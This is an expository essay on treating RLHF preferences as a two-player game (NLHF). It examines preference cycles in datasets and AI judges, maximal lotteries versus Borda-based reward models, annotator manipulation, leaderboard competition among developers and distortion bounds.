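Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models that had to carry out whichever task they chose. In one experiment, the tasks were questions from ten categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. The researchers formed 20 groups of questions, each with one question per category, and had each model choose between every pair within a group. This gave 900 comparisons and 2,400 complete triples per model. The researchers report that more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices.

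More capable models also had stronger preferences, with choice probabilities further from 50 percent. Stronger preferences would reduce cycles even if every model had a consistent ranking. In the Bradley-Terry example, raising the first two choice probabilities from 0.60 to 0.90 cuts the cycle rate from 22 percent to 2 percent. If the models made each choice only once, as the number of comparisons suggests, the decline in cycles doesn't show that more capable models have more transitive underlying preferences.

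The finding still matters for the rates from AI judges, because GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are well behind the best models of late 2026. Current judges may produce fewer cycles on the same responses, whatever the reason for the decline.

### Human annotators comparing responses

The evidence is weakest for the case that motivates the preference game, in which people compare several responses to the same prompt. The LFQA-HP-1M dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences, but Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates only for AI judges. A cycle rate for the human labels would not be useful, because at least 95% of them come from scores on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In the labels from these sites, a later comment is preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. Since the preferred comment always has the higher score, these labels can't form a cycle, however inconsistent the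 voters were.

MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with answers from six models, comes closer to what a test for cycles requires. Six answers make 15 pairs for each part of a question, or 2,400 possible comparisons in all. According to Wang, Zhang and Choi, people judged 1,814 of them, enough to complete many triples. The dataset also identifies who cast each vote, so researchers could look for people who voted on all three pairs of a triple and check their votes for cycles.

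But the 3,355 votes in MT-Bench average fewer than two per comparison, far below the 10 or so labels per pair that even the strongest pooled cycle requires. Only 961 comparisons received more than one vote. No one appears to have judged the same comparison twice, so if someone's votes formed a cycle, researchers couldn't tell whether it would recur.

In HelpSteer2, another dataset that Wang, Zhang and Choi describe, several people rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. One person's ratings on a single attribute always give a consistent order, so any cycle would have to come from pooling different people's ratings, as in the election surveys. If the same people rated all the responses to a prompt, such data could be used to measure how often pooling creates cycles, but not how often individuals form them.

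AI judges can't fill this gap either. Wang, Zhang and Choi checked whether people disagreed more where a judge's distribution of answers was more spread out, using the 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several votes. For GPT-4o, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.27. Because its uncertainty is a poor guide to human disagreement, cycles in its answers are unlikely to show where human preferences cycle.

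None of these datasets therefore shows how common cycles are in human feedback on language models, or what causes them. Pooling different people's preferences is a more plausible source than cycles within one person's preferences. People clearly disagree about responses, and pooling can produce cycles from ordinary disagreement, while the clearest individual cycles come from options that researchers designed to produce them. But the conclusion that pooling is more plausible is an inference from elections and gambles, and nobody can confirm it from comparisons in which each annotator sees one pair.

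A direct test could be done with 6,000 labels, less than twice as many as MT-Bench has. Fifty annotators could each label all three pairs of responses to 20 prompts, then label them again in a later session with the order reversed. Each annotator's error rate could be estimated from their repeated answers, and the combined votes would show whether the group's preferences form a cycle even when individual annotators' preferences do not.

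## Who the players are when preferences are treated as a game

In NLHF, both players are language models, and the people whose preferences set the payoffs do not play. The table compares this arrangement with a StarCraft match on the four features that justify equilibrium play and population training in competitive games.

| Feature | StarCraft match | Preference game |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A rival who can look for weaknesses and adapt | A second policy that exists only during training |
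| Payoff | A win or loss for the player | The share of annotators who prefer one response |
| Hidden moves | Each player sees only part of the map | Nobody is waiting to counter the response |
| Number of strategies | Too many to list | Too many to list |

Only the last row matches, and it is a reason to search for good responses through training, but not to aim for the equilibrium.

### A rival that exists only during training

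Munos and colleagues seek a policy that annotators prefer to any alternative, and observe that this goal "implicitly defines a two-player game". In their main algorithm, the second player is a blend of the model's current version and the version it started from. In another, the second player approximates a running average of past versions. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* notes that, because the game is symmetric, developers need to maintain only one policy during training, which helps when each policy has billions of parameters.

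Other descriptions sound more combative. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, the second policy "plays the adversary". Voting theorists, who call the equilibrium strategy a maximal lottery, use similar language. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes an attacker and a defender who each choose a distribution over candidates. These two roles are a way of setting up the calculation and don't correspond to anyone in an election.

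A StarCraft player who spots an early attack can build defences, but two responses to a question about a job offer are finished texts, and neither changes because of the other. If annotators prefer C to A, the policy that produced A is not itself harmed. Halpern and colleagues describe reward modelling as a form of preference aggregation when annotators disagree, and the payoffs in the preference game also aggregate preferences. A loss in this game therefore matters only if people are worse served.

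Randomizing also loses its usual purpose of hiding a move from an opponent, because a chatbot user usually sees one response and has no counter-move to prepare. Developers may still want variety for other reasons, such as giving a different answer to a user who asks again.

The second player in the preference game chooses only responses, and the prompts come from a fixed distribution. This player therefore does not represent the real adversaries among users, who attack chatbots by writing prompts designed to produce harmful answers.

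### What the worst-case guarantee covers

Minimax reasoning can be used without a real adversary. An engineer designs a bridge for the heaviest load it might carry, and a statistician may pick the method with the smallest worst-case error, though neither thinks anyone is trying to defeat them. On this reading, the equilibrium guarantees that annotators will prefer the equilibrium policy's response at least half the time, whatever alternative policy someone proposes.

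Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, adopt the equilibrium without mentioning any rival. They describe it as a solution that always exists and agrees with the Condorcet winner when there is one. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) uses stronger terms, calling an equilibrium policy "resistant to exploitation by competing policies".

"Exploitation" is misleading here because the developers did not deploy the worst alternative policy, so it can't do anything to users. If there is a harm, it is that people would have been better off with that alternative. The next table shows whether they would have been for the 40/35/25 population, where the equilibrium gives A 50 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 30 percent.

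| Policy | Win rate against its strongest alternative | Annotators who prefer another particular response to the one drawn | Annotators who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 40% | 60% | 35% |
| Always B | 35% | 65% | 25% |
| Always C | 25% | 75% | 40% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 65.5% on average | 34.5% |

The equilibrium does best in the first column, where the alternative is fixed before the policy draws its response. After the draw, a majority prefers some other response, whether the user gets A, B or C. The policy is then like a rock-paper-scissors player whose opponent moves second. Measured after the draw, always giving A is better than the equilibrium, and always giving B leaves the fewest people with their last choice. Pairwise preferences don't show how much worse a last choice is than a second choice, so they aren't enough to decide which column should count.

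The first column matters to a developer who replaces a chatbot whenever annotators prefer a new candidate. Starting from A, the developer could switch to C, then to B, then back to A, with majority support each time. If the developer deployed the equilibrium mixture instead, no candidate would beat it and the switching would stop. This would prevent the modest but real harm of the developer paying for updates that only led back to A, and of users having to get used to them.

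The guarantee also averages over annotators. With a 51-to-49 split between two responses, the same 49 percent of annotators lose every time. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* makes a related criticism, that a response some people love and others hate can have the same average as one that most people find acceptable. Other methods take the worst case over people, who can actually be harmed. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discuss one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the result for whichever annotator fares worst.

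#### A guarantee in terms of people's own costs

The best argument for the equilibrium as a safeguard comes from voting theory. Suppose annotators and responses are points in some space of opinions, and each annotator ranks nearer responses higher. The developers know the pairwise preference table but not the distances. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) shows that the equilibrium's expected total distance from the annotators is at most three times that of the response with the smallest total. No rule that uses only the pairwise table can guarantee a lower ratio.

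This example comes close to the limit. Suppose 51 percent of annotators are almost midway between two responses, at a distance of about 1 from each, but lean slightly toward X. The other 49 percent are at distance 0 from Y and 2 from X. The equilibrium always gives X, whose average distance from the annotators is 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 2 = 1.49. The average distance for Y is 0.51, so the ratio is about 2.9.

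According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, every rule in earlier work with a ratio below 3 mixes the equilibrium, or an approximation to it, with another voting rule. So the equilibrium can protect real people even when there is no opponent. But a ratio of 3 is a loose limit, and the result applies to the unmodified game, not to the version with a KL penalty that developers train toward. The result also assumes that each person's preferences are consistent, because distances always give a transitive ranking. It can therefore support using the equilibrium for cycles that appear when people's preferences are pooled, but not for cycles in one person's choices.

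#### Responses that change the equilibrium

Taking the worst case over alternatives means that adding a response can make an existing one more likely. In the job-offer example, if A and B were the only responses, the equilibrium would always give A, which two thirds of annotators prefer. Adding C completes the cycle and raises B's probability from 0 to 1/3. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) proves that this can happen, using the same kind of example.

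Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, yet a third of users now get B. In a contest this would make sense, because B beats C and an opponent might play C. Here no opponent will play C, so the reason for giving B has to come from what people think of all three responses together, which is a question about voting.

### Developers who compete for users

Companies that build chatbots do have rivals. In *Dueling Algorithms* (2011), Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues studied this kind of competition between search engines. A user looks for one page on two engines and chooses the engine that ranks it higher. Each company wants users to choose its engine, so the payoffs reflect what the players themselves want. The game is symmetric and constant-sum, like the preference game, and some randomized way of ranking pages wins at least half the time against any rival.

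Suppose there are ten pages, each about equally likely to be the one the user wants. Listing them from most to least likely minimizes how far users search on average. A rival can take that list, move the first page to the end, and move the others up one place. The rival's list ranks nine of the ten pages higher, so it wins about 90 percent of the time. Yet users search no less on average, because those nine pages each move up one place and the other moves down nine. If the first page is slightly more likely than the rest, the rival's list is worse for users on average and still wins almost as often.

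Winning more comparisons therefore doesn't always mean serving users better, even when the rival is real. Other standard methods are less vulnerable. For example, a rival can beat ordinary binary search at most 5/8 of the time. Immorlica and colleagues left open whether competition helps or hurts users overall, since someone who checks both engines gets the better of two rankings. In *Price of Competition and Dueling Games*, Dehghani, HajiAghayi and colleagues (2016) later showed that the ranking duel's "price of competition", which compares the quality at equilibrium with the best possible, is at least 0.25.

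Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, is a close counterpart for language models. Users learn the models' names only after voting (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The models answer without seeing each other's text, and their developers gain from a high rank.

Under some conditions, this contest would give developers a reason to mix responses. Suppose every prompt produced the 40/35/25 preferences and three developers always answered A, B and C respectively. B has the highest average win rate against the other two, 55 percent, so the other developers might switch to it. A would then be the best reply, followed by C and then B again as developers kept switching. A developer who used the equilibrium mixture would win at least half of its comparisons on average, whatever the others answered. This would protect the developer's rank, but users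 would be no better served than in the search example.

Researchers have documented other forms of competition on Arena. Its ranking uses Bradley-Terry scores that give every pair of models equal weight, so it rewards a model for a high average win rate against the field, not for a good result against the rival most likely to beat it. Developers also lack the common set of responses that both players in the preference game choose from. One company's model may solve problems that another's can't, and the equilibrium offers no protection against that.

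Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model these differences directly. Each developer divides investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics, and tries to maximize its average win rate minus its costs. They prove that an equilibrium in which no developer randomizes exists if returns to investment diminish fast enough. In one of their examples, each of two developers is four times as productive at one capability as at the other, and at equilibrium each invests only in its stronger capability.

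Raman and colleagues also examined Arena ratings for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. When a developer was 10 points further behind the leader in a category, its next release improved by 4.8 points more on average. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, and the gap to the 50th by 66 percent. This pattern is consistent with developers responding to their rivals from one release to the next, although the researchers say their data can't show that the leaderboard caused it.

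Developers can also influence their rank through the models they enter. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, show that a developer can benefit from submitting copies of the same model. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, and the developer benefits from the copy with the most favorable set. Luck matters because the top models are close. When the paper was written, the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58 percent of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a related advantage: a few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. In its simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

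Hays and colleagues assume that voters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the preferences contain no cycle, but the contest between developers is still strategic. Their remedy changes the ranking rule. Each developer ranks its own models, and if the votes put some of them in a different order, the rule gives all of those models the lowest of their scores. Submitting an extra copy of a model then brings very little advantage, and the possible gain shrinks as votes accumulate. Mixing responses would not address the problem.

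### Annotators who misreport

Annotators can be strategic too. One who wants a chatbot to favour certain views might label comparisons to push it that way. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) cites findings that paid workers may misreport to increase their influence or their pay. In this game the players are annotators and their moves are labels. NLHF takes the labels as given and computes an equilibrium between policies, so its guarantee doesn't cover annotators who change the payoffs by misreporting.

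A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Ranking options by Borda score is not strategyproof. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) recounts that the French Academy of Sciences tried Borda's rule and gave it up for this reason. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons implicitly uses Borda scores, which can reward misreporting, and suggests that rules that pick a Condorcet winner whenever one exists are harder to manipulate. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that maximal lotteries avoid some manipulation because they are random.

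The equilibrium has both properties, but a single annotator can still manipulate it. If 100 annotators split 40/35/25, and one of the 35 who rank the responses B, C, A reports C, B, A instead, the only change in the pairwise table is that B's majority over C falls from 75 to 74. In a three-way cycle, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the false report lowers the probability of A, the annotator's last choice.

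| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest report** | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| **After one misreport** | 49.0% | 20.4% | 30.6% |

The annotator claimed to like B less than they do, which made B more likely to be chosen and A, their last choice, less likely. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) distinguishes two standards for random rules. The strong standard forbids any misreport that helps under at least one way of valuing the options, and the weak standard forbids only misreports that help under every way. This misreport helps under every way, so the rule that allows it fails even the weak standard. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) finds that maximal lotteries do meet a more limited condition, given an assumption about how to break ties.

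#### Gibbard's theorem

Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that very few random rules meet the strong standard. As *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) explains, the theorem applies when there are three or more options and no voter's ranking has ties. Any strategyproof rule must then be a lottery over unilateral rules, each of which depends on only one voter's ranking, and duple rules, each of which can select only two of the options.

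Drawing an annotator at random and giving their favourite response is a lottery over unilateral rules. In the 40/35/25 population, this gives A 40 percent of the time, B 35 percent and C 25 percent. Nobody gains by lying, because an annotator's report matters only when they are drawn, and then it alone decides the result. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, note that if nobody can gain by lying and the rule never chooses a response that everyone likes less than some other, the rule must pick one voter by lottery and give that voter's favourite.

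We can build the other type by drawing two responses at random and returning the one the majority prefers. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) lists this rule, called randomized Copeland, as strategyproof. Annotators have no reason to lie, because their votes can't affect which pair is drawn. In the 40/35/25 population, each response has a probability of one third. But the rule misses the Condorcet winner whenever it isn't in the pair, so with 100 responses it would return that winner only 2 percent of the time.

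Randomness can therefore protect against misreporting only in these restricted forms. The equilibrium depends on every annotator and every pair of responses at once, which the theorem doesn't allow.

#### Strategyproof training

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this kind of result to RLHF. In their model, each of k annotators has a consistent reward function, and the developers want the policy with the highest average reward. They show that one strategic annotator can make an existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad policy. In their example, the annotator exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about.

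They also prove that any fully strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy. For example, suppose each of k annotators has a favourite response that is worthless to everyone else, and all of them like one compromise almost as much as their favourite. Choosing a random annotator's favourite satisfies only one of the k, while the compromise nearly satisfies all of them.

The proposed method leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. It fits a separate reward model to each annotator, takes the median of each fitted parameter across annotators, and uses cautious estimates where data are scarce. An annotator who is already above the median on some parameter can't raise the median by exaggerating. Under additional assumptions about the available policies and the coverage of the data, the possible gain from misreporting shrinks as each annotator labels more comparisons. The method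 requires a record of which annotator gave each label, and the preference game's payoff table doesn't include that information.

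## The equilibrium as a voting rule

The equilibrium of the preference game can also be justified without reference to players, as a voting rule that turns a group's preferences into a probability for each option. Kreweras described a version in 1965, and Fishburn studied it in more detail in 1984. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered it independently. It is usually called the maximal lottery, though Wang and colleagues call it the von Neumann winner in their comparison of RLHF with standard reinforcement learning.

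A lottery here is a probability distribution over responses. One lottery's margin against another is the average margin between a response drawn from the first and a response drawn from the second. A lottery is maximal if its margin against every other lottery is at least zero. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) calls these lotteries "probabilistic Condorcet winners". Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, even when no single response beats all the others.

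*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that NLHF and its variants approximate the maximal lottery rule, and argues that developers should adopt NLHF for that reason. The match is exact for a single prompt with finitely many responses and no KL penalty.

### The lottery in the 40/35/25 example

In the 40/35/25 population, A leads B by a margin of 0.3, B leads C by 0.5, and C leads A by 0.2. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the lottery gives to the three responses. Its average margin against itself is zero, so if it beat one of the responses it uses, it would have to lose to another. Its margin against each response must therefore be exactly zero:

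- against A: 0.2c − 0.3b = 0
- against B: 0.3a − 0.5c = 0
- against C: 0.5b − 0.2a = 0

Since the probabilities sum to 1, the solution is 50 percent for A, 20 percent for B and 30 percent for C.

Kreweras's version uses only the winner of each majority vote, which gives each response a third, while NLHF corresponds to the version with margins.

### Why reward models follow the Borda score

A reward model fitted to the same annotators' preferences ranks the responses differently. If developers sample every pair equally often, it ranks them by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the others. B's Borda score is (0.35 + 0.75)/2 = 0.55.

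| | First choices | Borda score | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40% | 0.525 | 50% |
| **B** | 35% | 0.550 | 20% |
| **C** | 25% | 0.425 | 30% |

The reward model ranks B first, while the lottery gives B the lowest probability.

Halpern and colleagues prove the connection to Borda scores in a few lines. At the best fit, no small change to the scores makes the labels more probable. For a response y, this means that

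average of P(y ≻ z) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

where both averages run over the responses z that developers sample for comparison. The left side is the Borda score of y, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y. The predicted win rate rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score. Zermelo had already found this equation in a 1929 paper on ranking tournament results.

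In the example, the fitted model matches each response's average but mispredicts every pair. It predicts that 52 percent of annotators prefer B to A, when only 35 percent do.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. Real reward models use the same parameters to score all responses, which can cause worse errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple linear reward model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. Developers also often replace each pair's labels with the majority vote before fitting the model. A response's score then rises with the number of majority votes it wins, and in this example each response wins one.

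High Borda scores tend to go to responses that many people find acceptable, such as B, which only 25 percent of annotators rank last. Critics object that Borda scores favour bland responses, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that the scores can override a majority. In their example, three people rank three colours in the order blue, red, green, and two people rank them red, green, blue. Red wins seven of its ten comparisons, blue wins six and green wins two, so a reward model would rank red first, although three of the five people like blue best. If green were not an option, it would rank blue first. The maximal lottery picks blue with or without green.

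Whether blue is the better choice depends on how strongly people feel. Red is everyone's first or second choice, while two people rank blue last. Blue is a Condorcet winner, so the example contains no cycle. Much of the argument for the lottery is therefore an argument for majority rule over Borda scores, and that argument would be just as strong if cycles never occurred.

### Two axioms that single out the lottery

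Voting theorists often defend a rule by proving that no other rule satisfies certain conditions, called axioms. Brandl and colleagues use two axioms to defend the maximal lottery in this way.

Population consistency requires that if two groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too. Suppose one group is the 40/35/25 population. A second group of equal size divides evenly among the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC, so its majorities form the reverse cycle. Kreweras's version picks each response with probability one third in both groups. But when the groups combine, 50.8 percent prefer B to A and 54.2 percent prefer B to C, so his version always picks B, which violates the axiom.

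The version with margins always satisfies it. If a lottery has an average margin of at least zero against every response in both groups, its margin against each response in the combined group is a weighted average of its margins in the two groups, so it is also at least zero.

Composition consistency concerns variants, which are responses that every annotator ranks next to each other, as they might two wordings of the same answer. Adding a variant of one response must not change the probabilities of the others, and the variants must divide their total in the same proportions as if they were the only options. Suppose response A has a probability of 50 percent, and we replace it with two wordings of A. If 60 percent of annotators prefer the first wording, the two together should still get 50 percent. The lottery would always pick the first wording if these were the only options, so the first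 wording gets the whole 50 percent.

Reward models fail this test. If annotators split evenly between the two wordings of A, each wording has a Borda score of (0.50 + 0.65 + 0.40)/3, or about 0.517. B's score falls to (0.35 + 0.35 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.483, because B is now compared twice with A, which beats it. Adding a second copy of A therefore moves A ahead of B.

Brandl and colleagues prove that the maximal lottery is the only rule that satisfies both axioms, given some background conditions. They also prove that no rule satisfies both if it can only name a winner or a set of tied winners. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, carry the result over to groups with a finite number of voters, using four background conditions:

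- Copying the whole group does not change the result.
- If a single voter prefers x to y, the rule does not always pick y.
- A very small group added to a very large one can do no more than break ties.
- Adding one suitable voter is enough to break any tie.

Brandl and Brandt leave open whether the theorem needs the first condition, but show that it needs each of the last three. For example, a rule that accepts every possible lottery satisfies both axioms, and only the tie-breaking condition excludes it. The theorem also assumes an infinite supply of possible options. With a finite supply, other rules can satisfy the axioms, but they can choose only lotteries that are approximately maximal.

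The weak point in this argument is composition consistency, which requires more than protection against duplicates. Giving a random annotator's favourite response is strategyproof and satisfies population consistency, and duplicates of one response don't affect the probabilities of the others. But suppose half the annotators rank X first, and the other half rank two wordings of Y above X. Everyone who favours X prefers wording Y1 to Y2, but only a third of those who favour Y do, so two thirds of all annotators prefer Y1. The rule nevertheless picks Y2 twice as often as Y1, while composition consistency requires it to pick Y1 twice as often as Y2.

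Drawing an annotator at random gives Y1 a probability of 1/6 and Y2 a probability of 1/3, because the people who favour X never affect how the other half's share is divided. Composition consistency requires the reverse, 1/3 for Y1 and 1/6 for Y2. Someone who thinks each group should control its own share of the outcomes has a good reason to reject this axiom, and without it, other rules become possible besides the maximal lottery. With just two options, the remaining conditions allow everything from majority rule to giving each option a probability equal to its share of support.

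### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and annotators may not rank them all next to each other. Composition consistency gives no protection in that case. Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy of a response can affect the lottery no matter how close it is to the original.

This can happen when two responses are almost tied. Suppose 51 percent of annotators prefer X to Y, so the lottery always picks X. A slightly better wording of Y wins over another 2 percent, so 51 percent now prefer the new wording to X. If most annotators also prefer it to the original Y, the lottery always picks the new wording, and the probability of X falls from 1 to 0. An even closer copy could have the same effect if X's lead over Y were smaller. In the 40/35/25 example, where no two responses are nearly tied, a close copy of A would change the probabilities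 only slightly.

Developers can also make reward fitting more resistant to near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a method by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response. Responses in a crowded region then count for less, and adding a near-copy barely changes the scores. The method depends on how developers choose to measure similarity, and a policy with a weak KL penalty could still switch between two responses whose scores are almost equal. Resistance to duplicates is therefore a reason to avoid ordinary reward fitting, but only a modest reason to prefer the game.

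### How satisfied people are on average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, defend the equilibrium by its effect on people's average satisfaction. They suppose that each person gives every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses by their own Bradley-Terry model:

probability of preferring x to y = 1 / (1 + exp(η(u(y) − u(x))))

The number η measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the method's policy. The earlier limit of 3 relies on the assumption that people's costs are distances, which this model does not require.

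Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of NLHF is at most

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

If each person gives only one label and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a lower figure. The next table compares this limit with the one they prove for reward fitting without a KL penalty.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Limit for NLHF | Limit for reward fitting |
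|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The true figure for reward fitting may be lower than the one in the last column, but when η is large it is at least about η, which is roughly twice the figure for NLHF.

The proof starts from the fact that the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every alternative, including the policy that would satisfy people most. A win rate of one half then has to be converted into a statement about utility. Over the range that matters, the logistic curve lies between two straight lines, which gives

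P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ η × (U(x)/4 − m × U(y))

where U is average utility and m is the average slope of the curve between 0 and η. Now let x be the equilibrium policy and y the most satisfying one. The left side is at least zero, so the most satisfying policy's average utility can't exceed the equilibrium's by a factor of more than 1/(4m), which equals the limit above. The proof for reward fitting needs two steps of this kind, so its limit is the square.

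In this argument, the second player stands for a policy that people would have liked better, so guarding against it protects their interests even though no one is competing.

An example with η = 5 shows why no method can do better. In it, 4.8 percent of people value response X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value X at 0 and everything else at 0.02. Every comparison splits evenly, because the few people who love X choose it almost every time, and the many who slightly prefer something else choose almost at random. X has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other response, but no method can distinguish it from the others using the labels alone.

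The limit on NLHF's distortion still holds with a KL penalty, provided we compare its policy only with others that move no further from the starting model. Under the same penalty, the distortion of reward fitting can grow exponentially in η. Gölz and colleagues give an example in which most comparisons involve a popular response c that the starting model almost never produces. The scores of two other responses, a and b, then mainly reflect how they do against c, which can put a and b in the wrong order. The penalty keeps c rare, so the policy mostly produces a or b, and it favors the worse one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when the comparisons use responses that the starting model tends to give.

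These results make a good case for the equilibrium when people disagree, whether or not their majorities form a cycle. But the results rely on people sometimes choosing the response they value less, and doing so more often when the difference in value is small. This pattern is how labels reflect the strength of a preference. The limit grows with η, so it guarantees almost nothing for annotators who always follow a fixed ranking, like those in the 40/35/25 population.

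### Does the lottery preserve disagreement?

Liu and colleagues argue that NLHF can preserve minority preferences. They prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that every such mixture contains at least three responses. Since Condorcet winners become rare in their random models, they expect NLHF to give varied answers. Some of that variety, however, would come from who happened to be on the panel.

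A mixture also does not necessarily represent the people who disagree. If people split 51 to 49 between two responses, the lottery always chooses the majority's response. A rule that chose each response in proportion to its support would sometimes give the minority its preference, but it would satisfy 0.51² + 0.49², or 50.02 percent of people on average, compared with 51 percent under majority rule. Brandl and colleagues mention a 1977 comparison by Fishburn and Gehrlein that also found higher expected satisfaction under majority rule. The lottery therefore has a reasonable defence in this case, but it is based on satisfying more people rather than on diversity.

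In a cycle, the lottery's probabilities can differ widely from how much support each response has. B has 35 percent of first choices and the highest Borda score, but the lottery gives it only 20 percent. C is last on both measures and gets 30 percent. B's probability is low because it increases with the margin between the other two responses, and C leads A by only a small margin.

A response can even become more probable by losing support, and the misreporting annotator exploited this effect. If 10 percent of the population sincerely switched from ranking B, C, A to ranking C, B, A, the probability of B would rise from 20 to 25 percent.

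The mixtures also tend to contain few options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig with up to 30 options, in which the lottery included fewer than four on average.

#### Changing the payoff

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask whether a different payoff would give better results. They replace the probability P(y ≻ y′) in the game with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), where Ψ can be any function.

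One property they test is Smith consistency. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response, and in the 40/35/25 example it contains all three. A game is Smith consistent if its equilibrium uses only responses from this set. Assuming no ties and a Ψ that is continuous at 1/2, Shi and colleagues prove that this requires exactly two conditions:

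- Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2

In other words, a win and the corresponding loss must cancel out, and losing must be worse than tying. The ordinary payoff, Ψ(t) = t, and the log odds, log(t/(1 − t)), both meet these conditions. With log odds, the 40/35/25 example gives about 52 percent A, 19 percent B and 29 percent C. Smith consistency therefore rules out clearly worse responses but leaves open how to divide the probability among the rest, which the axioms of Brandl and colleagues settle for those who accept them.

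The first condition can fail in practice. Developers estimate P(y ≻ y′) with a trained model, and its estimates of P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) may not sum to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee that they will, so training on them could lead to responses outside the Smith set. Always giving the Condorcet winner is easier, because it is enough that the estimated payoff for a tie is correct and the model gets the winner of every majority vote right.

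Shi and colleagues also consider preference matching, which requires the policy to reproduce a target distribution that fully reflects people's differing preferences. If people split 51 to 49 between two responses, for example, the policy might have to give the first 51 percent of the time and the second 49 percent. They prove that no smooth payoff learnable from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to the target, even if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

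Part of the conflict comes from the Bradley-Terry model, under which the response with the highest score is a Condorcet winner. A game that always picks Condorcet winners therefore gives every other response zero probability. The theorem also covers games that do not always pick them, so giving up that property would not solve the problem. Developers who want each response's probability to follow its support need a different kind of rule, such as a proportional one.

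### Objections to randomizing

Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would object to choosing a president by lottery. They think lotteries are better suited to small decisions that a group makes often, such as where coworkers eat lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. Over many draws, good and bad results even out.

A chatbot answers many questions, but a user may ask about a job offer only once. That user might get C while someone in the same position gets A, for no reason either could discover. Averaging over millions of conversations does not help the user who got the worse advice.

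The draw also ignores what the user wants. If users have the same preferences as the annotators in the 40/35/25 example, the chance that a user gets their own first choice is

0.40 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.345

Always giving A would satisfy 40 percent of users. Randomizing here would satisfy fewer, though it would give more users a chance of getting an answer they like.

Randomizing can still be worthwhile. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider three people, Ana, Bob and Carla, whose rankings of three colours form an evenly balanced cycle. They argue that a policy that gives each colour equally often would be better aligned than one that always gives the same colour because of noise in training. Whichever colour is given, one person gets their first choice, another their second and another their last, so the two policies do equally well on any single answer. But a policy that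 always gives Ana's favourite benefits her every time, while the lottery gives all three people the same chances. This matters more if the same people would otherwise lose on many prompts.

Brandl and colleagues also suggest reading the probabilities as shares of something divisible, such as time or money. A chatbot could cover several views in one answer. But annotators would first have to compare that combined answer with the others, because an answer that is half A and half C might please nobody.

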